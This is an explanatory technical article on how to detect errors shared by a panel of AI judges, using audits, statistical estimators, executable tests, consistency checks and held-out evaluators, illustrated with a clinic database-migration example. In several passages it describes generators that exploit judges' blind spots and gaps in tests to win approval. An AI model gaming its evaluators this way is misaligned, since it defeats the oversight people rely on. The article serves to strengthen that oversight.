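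Tuning a judge on a small or narrow set of labels can also fit it to those cases rather than to human judgement in general. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes six rounds of adjustments to a judge of code quality, checked against expert labels for 54 software repositories. Tuning on a subset of ten cases had this effect. Four rounds of refining the marking instructions did not improve results on the full set, and the only gain came from making the judge write its reasons before its score. The ten cases were not chosen for disagreement, but an operator who repeatedly tunes a panel on a short list of cases its judges disagree on could get the same result.

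None of the disputed cases will have the hidden flaw, no matter how many the operator collects, so the operator will never have a label for training the judges to detect it.

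## Checks that can find what the disagreement rule misses

An operator has to check undisputed plans to get labels for flaws that no judge flags. The most direct way is a random audit, in which people read a random sample of the plans that every judge approved.

### Random audits of unanimous approvals

Suppose reviewers audit 300 of the clinic's roughly 8,400 unanimous approvals and find nothing wrong. If a share p of the approvals is flawed, the chance that all 300 are sound is (1 − p)^300. That chance falls to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%, so the operator can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the approvals are flawed. This is weak assurance, because about 84 of the 8,400 plans could still be flawed.

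In the blind-spot example, 20 approved plans have a flaw that all three judges miss. The chance that 300 audits include at least one of them is 1 − (1 − 20/8,400)^300, or about 51%. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 1,200 audits, or 200 hours of reading. But if the flaw stays equally common, an operator who audits 300 approvals from every batch of 10,000 plans has a 94% chance of finding it within four batches.

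Finding a flaw in one approved plan can help correct others. A reviewer who notices that a plan relies on an outdated database feature can search the other approvals for that feature and write a test for it. Audits can reveal a shared error if the reviewer recognises the flaw, but they don't reduce the error until somebody acts on the finding.

Lawyers who use software to find relevant documents have a similar problem with the documents that nobody reads. They call the share of those documents that are relevant "elusion". *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" in the field on random samples of 2,399 documents, which is enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. A sample of that size is too small to measure rare flaws precisely. At the blind spot's rate of 0.24%, its margin of error would be about 0.2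 points, almost as large as the rate itself.

### Evidence that goes out of date

An audit describes only what the generator was producing when the sample was drawn. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, builds this limit into a rule for payment fraud. A model scores each transaction, and analysts check a random share of those that would otherwise go through unread. The system may approve a range of scores automatically only if the audits support an error rate below a set limit, after an allowance for how much the rate may have changed since. If the audits find no errors, the number needed is

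audits = log δ / log(1 − (limit − allowance))

where δ is the acceptable chance of wrongly authorising automatic approval. With a limit of 1% and δ at 5%, the operator needs 299 audits if nothing has changed, and 598 with an allowance of half a percentage point. If the allowance is as large as the limit, no number of audits is enough.

Deng proves that some assumption about how fast the error rate can change is unavoidable, because without one, past verdicts are compatible with any current rate. In simulations where the true rate had drifted just above the limit, assuming no change led to wrongful authorisation in up to 99.96% of runs, compared with about 4% with the correct allowance for change. The clinic's operator should therefore start a new audit after retraining the generator or increasing the search budget.

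More auditing can reduce the total amount of human review. Deng simulated audits on records of e-commerce payments. At an audit rate of 5%, people had to check 27.0% of all transactions, because the evidence supported fewer automatic approvals and analysts had to decide the rest. At 10%, they checked 23.2%. At 30%, the audits themselves raised the figure to 37.6%.

### Dividing 500 reviews

Audits take reviewers' time away from disputed cases. The table shows 500 reviews divided between plans with one objection, which were the best to review first under the earlier assumptions, and randomly chosen unanimous approvals. It counts only the harm from flaws that reviewers find directly, at $2,000 per flaw.

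| Plans with one objection | Audits | Harm prevented if errors are independent | Harm prevented with the blind spot | Chance of finding the blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | $14,300 | $4,400 | 0% |
| 400 | 100 | $11,500 | $4,000 | 21% |
| 200 | 300 | $5,800 | $3,200 | 51% |
| 0 | 500 | $200 | $2,400 | 70% |

By this count, audits are a poor use of time whether or not the blind spot exists. They can be worthwhile if finding one of the 20 flaws lets the operator remove all of them, which would prevent $40,000 of harm. Moving 300 reviews from disputed plans to audits would then gain about $17,800 on average if the blind spot exists and lose about $8,400 if the errors are independent. The move is worthwhile if the operator thinks a blind spot of this size is at least 32% likely, or at least 4% likely if the flaw would otherwise continue through ten batches.

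An operator who expects to use the same judges for a long time should therefore reserve some of the budget for audits, even when disputed cases could use all of it.

### Auditing high-stakes plans more often

Counting flaws can be a poor way to measure harm. In Deng's data set of card payments, fraud's share of the money approved was about three times its share of the transactions approved. In another of Deng's data sets, of cryptocurrency transfers, fraud's share of the money was less than a twentieth of its share of the transactions.

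Auditors can select high-stakes cases more often and still estimate the overall flaw rate without bias, as long as every case has a known chance of selection above zero. The Horvitz-Thompson method does this by reweighting cases, as the caregiver study did. A flawed plan with a 10% chance of selection counts as ten flaws if selected and zero otherwise, so on average it counts as one.

Suppose 1,400 of the clinic's approved plans change live patient records and 7,000 change only test copies. The operator audits 210 of the first group (15%) and 90 of the second (about 1.3%). If reviewers find three flaws, all in plans that change live records, the estimate is 3/0.15 = 20 flaws among the 8,400 approvals. Treating the 300 audits as a simple random sample would give 84. Auditing the groups at such different rates makes the estimate less stable, because a single flaw found in the test-copy group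 would add about 78 to the total.

Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) studied this trade-off with the US tax authority, the IRS, in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*. The IRS audits some returns at random to estimate unpaid tax and others because they look suspicious. Using returns from 2006 to 2014, the researchers tested whether a single set of 600 audits a year could serve both purposes. The last column gives the standard deviation of the estimate as a percentage of the true value.

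| Choice of returns | Unpaid tax found | Average bias of the estimate | Spread of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| mostly targeted, some random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| weighted by risk, with known chances | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |

The first two methods estimated the total with a predictive model, which made the estimates vary less but biased them. Weighted selection recovered nearly as much tax and almost eliminated the bias, but any one year's estimate could easily be wrong by a third.

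The IRS gains from targeting audits because its model can identify returns that look suspicious. An operator who targeted audits using the panel's scores would tend to skip the plans in the panel's blind spot, because the judges score those plans well. Weighting audits by what a plan could damage is safer.

### Combining human and automated ratings

Automated ratings can reduce the number of human reviews even when they are biased. In Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, a language model rates every item and people rate a subsample, chosen with known probabilities. The estimate of average quality is then

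average automated rating of all items + average difference (human − automated) in the subsample.

Suppose the judges give the approved plans an average of 8.1 out of 10, and people rate the audited plans an average of 0.6 lower than the judges did. The estimate is then 8.1 − 0.6, or 7.5. If every judge is too generous by the same amount, subtracting the 0.6 corrects for it. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a closely related method, prediction-powered inference, which also remains unbiased when the automated metric is biased.

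The number of human reviews needed depends on R², the share of the variation in human ratings that the automated ratings can predict. If n\* human ratings alone would give the desired precision, and a model rates N items, Kim's formula can be rearranged to give the human sample:

human reviews = N(1 − R²) / (N/n\* − R²)

The table shows the result when the aim is to match the precision of 200 human ratings.

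| R² | Human reviews, with 2,000 automated ratings | Minimum, with unlimited automated ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.3 | 145 | 140 |
| 0.7 | 65 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 22 | 20 |

The last column is n\* × (1 − R²), which matches the rule of thumb in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) that the human sample shrinks by a fraction of about R². Reviewers should also rate more of the kinds of items for which the model predicts human ratings poorly. Kim finds that this saves up to 12.9% of reviews when R² is 0.8 for one kind of item and 0.1 for another, but barely 2% when the values are 0.6 and 0.3.

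For the clinic, using the votes reduces the number of human reviews needed to estimate the flaw rate over all plans, but not the rate among unanimous approvals. With the blind spot, the number of objections explains about 72% of the variation in whether a plan is flawed, so about 300 human reviews combined with the votes would estimate the generator's flaw rate over all 10,000 plans as precisely as 1,000 human reviews alone. Among the unanimous approvals, however, the votes are all the same, so R² is 0. The variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also implies that if a judge gives every case the same label, the combined estimate is exactly as uncertain as one from the human sample alone.

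Numerical scores might predict some of the flaws in approved plans, but errors that the evaluators share weaken that prediction too. Kim warns that if a pilot study overestimates R², the main study will have too few human reviews. The method also treats the human rating as correct, so it can't account for flaws that reviewers miss.

### Tests that run and outcomes that people can measure

An audit is one kind of external anchor, meaning evidence of quality from outside the panel. Executable tests are another, and they are often much cheaper. For example, a program can carry out the clinic's plan on a copy of the database and compare the records before and after, so the result doesn't depend on how convincing the plan sounds. Each plan that fails the test reveals a shared error, and rejecting those plans reduces the number of flaws the pipeline accepts.

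Tests cover only what somebody has thought to check and can run. Comparing records, for example, won't show that staff could see patient data they shouldn't during the move. A generator that learns from test results can also learn to exploit gaps in the tests. Tests also have to be suitably difficult. In one experiment in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, all of a small generator's programs failed their tests, so the results couldn't be used to compare the judges. Exact answers to school mathematics problems were more useful. They showed that when at least one candidate was correct, the panel ranked a correct one first only 62% of the time.

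Some flaws become visible only after the system acts, for example when patients arrive for appointments that are missing from the new database. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use such outcomes to adjust how cautious an AI agent is. Several overseers score each possible action and a safe default, such as doing nothing. The system then chooses the action with the highest value of

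usefulness − λ × (total difference between the overseers' scores for the action and for the default).

After each action, it observes the loss, from 0 for no harm to 1 for a violation, and updates λ:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − target)

Here η sets the size of the adjustment. With a target of 5% and η = 0.1, a violation raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless action lowers it by 0.005, so 19 harmless actions offset one violation. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run violation rate will not exceed the target, even if conditions change or an adversary chooses them. The proof requires that a high enough λ always leads to a safe action. In tests on software tasks and text-based games, violation rates closely matched the targets.

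This method limits the harm from shared errors without finding their cause. It depends on people noticing the harm. If a violation goes unrecorded, the system counts it as a success and becomes slightly less cautious. The same thing happens while an outcome that takes months to appear is still unknown. No later adjustment can undo a permanent loss of records.

### One stronger judge and the two-anchor method

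Using a stronger AI model as the anchor would be convenient, but when it is wrong and the panel is right, the panel will appear to share an error. Two such models may also judge the same outputs very differently. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families, neither of which was on the panel. The two models' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

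The two-anchor method can separate an anchor's errors from the panel's under certain conditions:

1. Subtract the first anchor's score for a plan from the panel's average. The result is the panel's error minus the first anchor's error.
2. Do the same with the second anchor.
3. Multiply the two results, and average the products over many plans.

If the panel's error is e and the anchors' errors are a and b, the average product is the average of e² − eb − ea + ab. When the three errors average zero and are uncorrelated, the last three terms average zero, leaving the variance of the panel's error. To remove any leniency that applies to a whole task, the full method compares two candidates for the same task and halves the product of their differences.

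Afrin and Shihab checked the method in a simulation of four judges in which the true variance was 0.625.

| Variance of each anchor's error | Estimate from one anchor | Estimate from two anchors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.621 | 0.621 |
| 0.25 | 0.871 | 0.622 |
| 0.5 | 1.121 | 0.623 |
| 1 | 1.626 | 0.623 |

Disagreement can then help isolate the shared error. The simulated judges' theoretical average disagreement was 0.375, so individual errors contribute 0.375/3 = 0.125 to the variance of the panel's average. The remaining 0.5 is shared error.

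The independence conditions are hard to meet with AI anchors. Suppose the panel's error is entirely shared and has a variance of 1, and both anchors make the same error at half the size. Subtracting either anchor removes half of the panel's error, so the method estimates a variance of 0.25, a quarter of the true value. Replacing one anchor with an exact test would raise the estimate only to 0.5. If the anchors share an error with each other but not with the panel, the method overstates the panel's error.

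Two anchors that work differently, such as an exact test and a held-out judge, are more likely to make unrelated errors than two language models are. Even then, the method measures the typical size of the panel's error over many plans and doesn't identify which plans are flawed. It can also need far more cases than an operator has, which is why its guarantee on the mathematics problems was useless.

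### Consistency checks

An operator can detect some shared errors without an anchor, because each judge's own answers contradict one another. For example, the operator could ask each judge, in separate calls, whether the clinic's plan backs up the records before deleting them, and whether it deletes them before backing them up. If the plan includes both steps, exactly one answer should be yes. If every judge answers yes to both questions, the operator knows they share an error, even without knowing the true order.

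Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call the rate of such joint contradictions the consistency floor, because two models must accept the same false statement at least that often. Suppose two models assess 100 pairs of opposite statements. They both accept the false statement in ten pairs, and in six of those they both accept the true one as well, which makes the floor 6%. In the other four pairs, at least one model rejects the true statement, so the check can't prove that they share an error.

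The disagreement rule is least able to catch consistent errors. If every judge answers that the plan backs up first and does not delete first, no one can tell from those answers whether the judges are all right or all wrong. Gorbett and colleagues prove that the floor is the highest lower limit anyone can establish from the answers alone, without further assumptions about which statements are true.

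In a test of 15 open-weight models on several sets of true and false statements, contradictions revealed 71–98% of the false statements that both models in a pair accepted, depending on the data set. But much of this success came from the models' tendency to answer yes to everything, and correcting for it lowered the range to 30–78%. On the three harder data sets, 8–37% of what a typical pair of models jointly accepted was false, but the floor could prove only 2–11%.

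Gorbett and colleagues also read the models' internal activations with probes, simple classifiers trained to recognise true statements. Both probes in a pair accepted 9.1% of false statements, compared with 13.3% for the models' text answers when the rates of yes answers were matched. The probes did better because they were more accurate, as their errors were at least as correlated as those of the text answers. The probes also tended to be wrong consistently, which made their shared errors harder to catch by looking for contradictions.

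When Gorbett and colleagues ranked jointly accepted statements by the confidence of the less confident probe, 23% of the statements in the least confident tenth were false, compared with 10% overall. A detector trained on examples of shared errors did better with one type of probe, but it lost much of its accuracy on unfamiliar data and sometimes did worse than chance. An operator with access to the judges' activations could make low-confidence approvals more likely to be audited, while keeping some chance of audit for every other approval. These results all come from fixed statements, and a generator optimised for approval might produce flaws that the models accept with high confidence.

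Opposite questions also need careful wording, because the same answer to both can be correct. In the clinic's example, both answers should be no if the plan never makes a backup, and both could reasonably be yes if it makes one before the deletion and another after.

### Evaluators that differ by design

Audits and consistency checks reveal shared errors, and choosing evaluators better can prevent some of them. Model family is a weak guide to that choice, as Kohli's panel showed. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests with one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share was 8.4% within families and 8.9% across them, a difference that could be due to chance.

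The effect is small because the share of flaws that two judges both miss depends on their miss rates as well as on the correlation between their errors. If each judge misses a share p of flaws and their errors have correlation ρ, the share that both miss is p² + ρp(1 − p). With a miss rate of 20%, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces this share from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering each miss rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. A judge whose errors are less correlated with the others' can therefore make the panel worse if it is also less accurate.

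In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, pretraining the reward models separately helped, but flaws that all of them scored highly remained. Giving evaluators different information or methods addresses the cause of an error more directly. If the clinic's judges all miss the same error because a database feature changed after their training, giving one of them the current documentation could help more than adding a fourth company's model.

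Suppose the judge with the documentation now catches 16 of the 20 hidden flaws. A majority vote would still let all 16 through, because the other two judges outvote it. A disagreement rule would send them to human review, and the average harm prevented by reviewing a plan with one objection would rise from $8.90 to about $33. The reviewer also needs the documentation, because without it they may side with the majority.

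Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, show how an operator can test for a suspected shared bias without human labels. They added an apology to the start of responses to prompts about harmful subjects and left the rest unchanged. Since the apology doesn't make the content safer, a sound judge should rate the two versions equally safe. The table shows how strongly some of the 11 judges they tested favoured the altered version. A score of 100 means the judge always preferred the altered version, and −100 means it always preferred the original.

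| Judge | Added apology | Added fake source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | −10 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | −4 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 66 | −19 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 48 | 2 |
| Command R | −49 | −48 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | −2 |

A panel of the first three would often agree that the apology made a response safer, even though they come from two companies. Adding Command R would create disagreement, and averaging it with the smaller Llama model would almost cancel the apology bias. But that pair would still be strongly biased against responses that cite a fake source. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that panels chosen with these biases in mind were more robust, though even the best remained sensitive to such features. Neither larger judges nor those that agreed more often with people were reliably more robust.

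These models are old, and the apology had a much smaller effect when judges compared responses from two different models. The test is easy to repeat on current judges. It reveals a bias only if someone thinks to test the relevant feature, so a list of features from past audits would be a good place to start.

### Smaller searches

Selecting from fewer candidates reduces how much the judges' shared error inflates the winning score. It doesn't reduce or reveal the shared error itself, and it lowers the expected quality of the selected output. In the earlier model of four judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, cutting the search from 32 candidates to four halves both the expected overstatement of the selected output's quality, from 1.0 points to 0.5, and its real improvement over a random candidate, from 1.6 points to 0.8.

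The trade-off is better when the danger is a rare flaw that gets a candidate selected whenever it appears. If 0.2% of candidates have such a flaw, it appears in 6.2% of submitted plans with 32 candidates per task and 0.8% with four. Using four instead of 32 gives up half of the improvement in quality but reduces the number of flawed plans to about an eighth. That could be worthwhile for plans that change patient records, but probably not for choosing the wording of a newsletter.

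### Holding back one evaluator

Another option is to leave one judge out of selection and use it only to score the winners. If the panel scores the winning plans much higher than the held-out judge does, selection has probably exploited errors that the held-out judge doesn't share.

How much this check reveals depends on how independent the held-out judge's errors are from the panel's. In the same model, suppose three of the four judges choose the best of 32 candidates and the fourth scores the winner. The three overstate the winner's quality by 1.07 points on average, and the fourth overstates it by 0.80 points because it shares part of their error. The operator therefore sees a gap of only 0.27 points, a quarter of the real overstatement. If the fourth judge's errors were independent of the panel's, the gap would show the full overstatement. Selecting with three judges instead of four lowers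 quality by only about 0.02 points.

The held-out judge in Zhou's experiment shared many of the panel's errors, while the one in Wang's experiment shared few errors with the weakest training judge. An operator can tell which case applies only by comparing the held-out judge with an external anchor on the generator's current output.

A held-out judge also loses its value if its verdicts influence which plans are selected. If the generator revises plans until the held-out judge approves them, that judge becomes a fourth member of the panel. The operator should send the judge's objections to a person instead, and keep the judge's scores out of the generator's training data.
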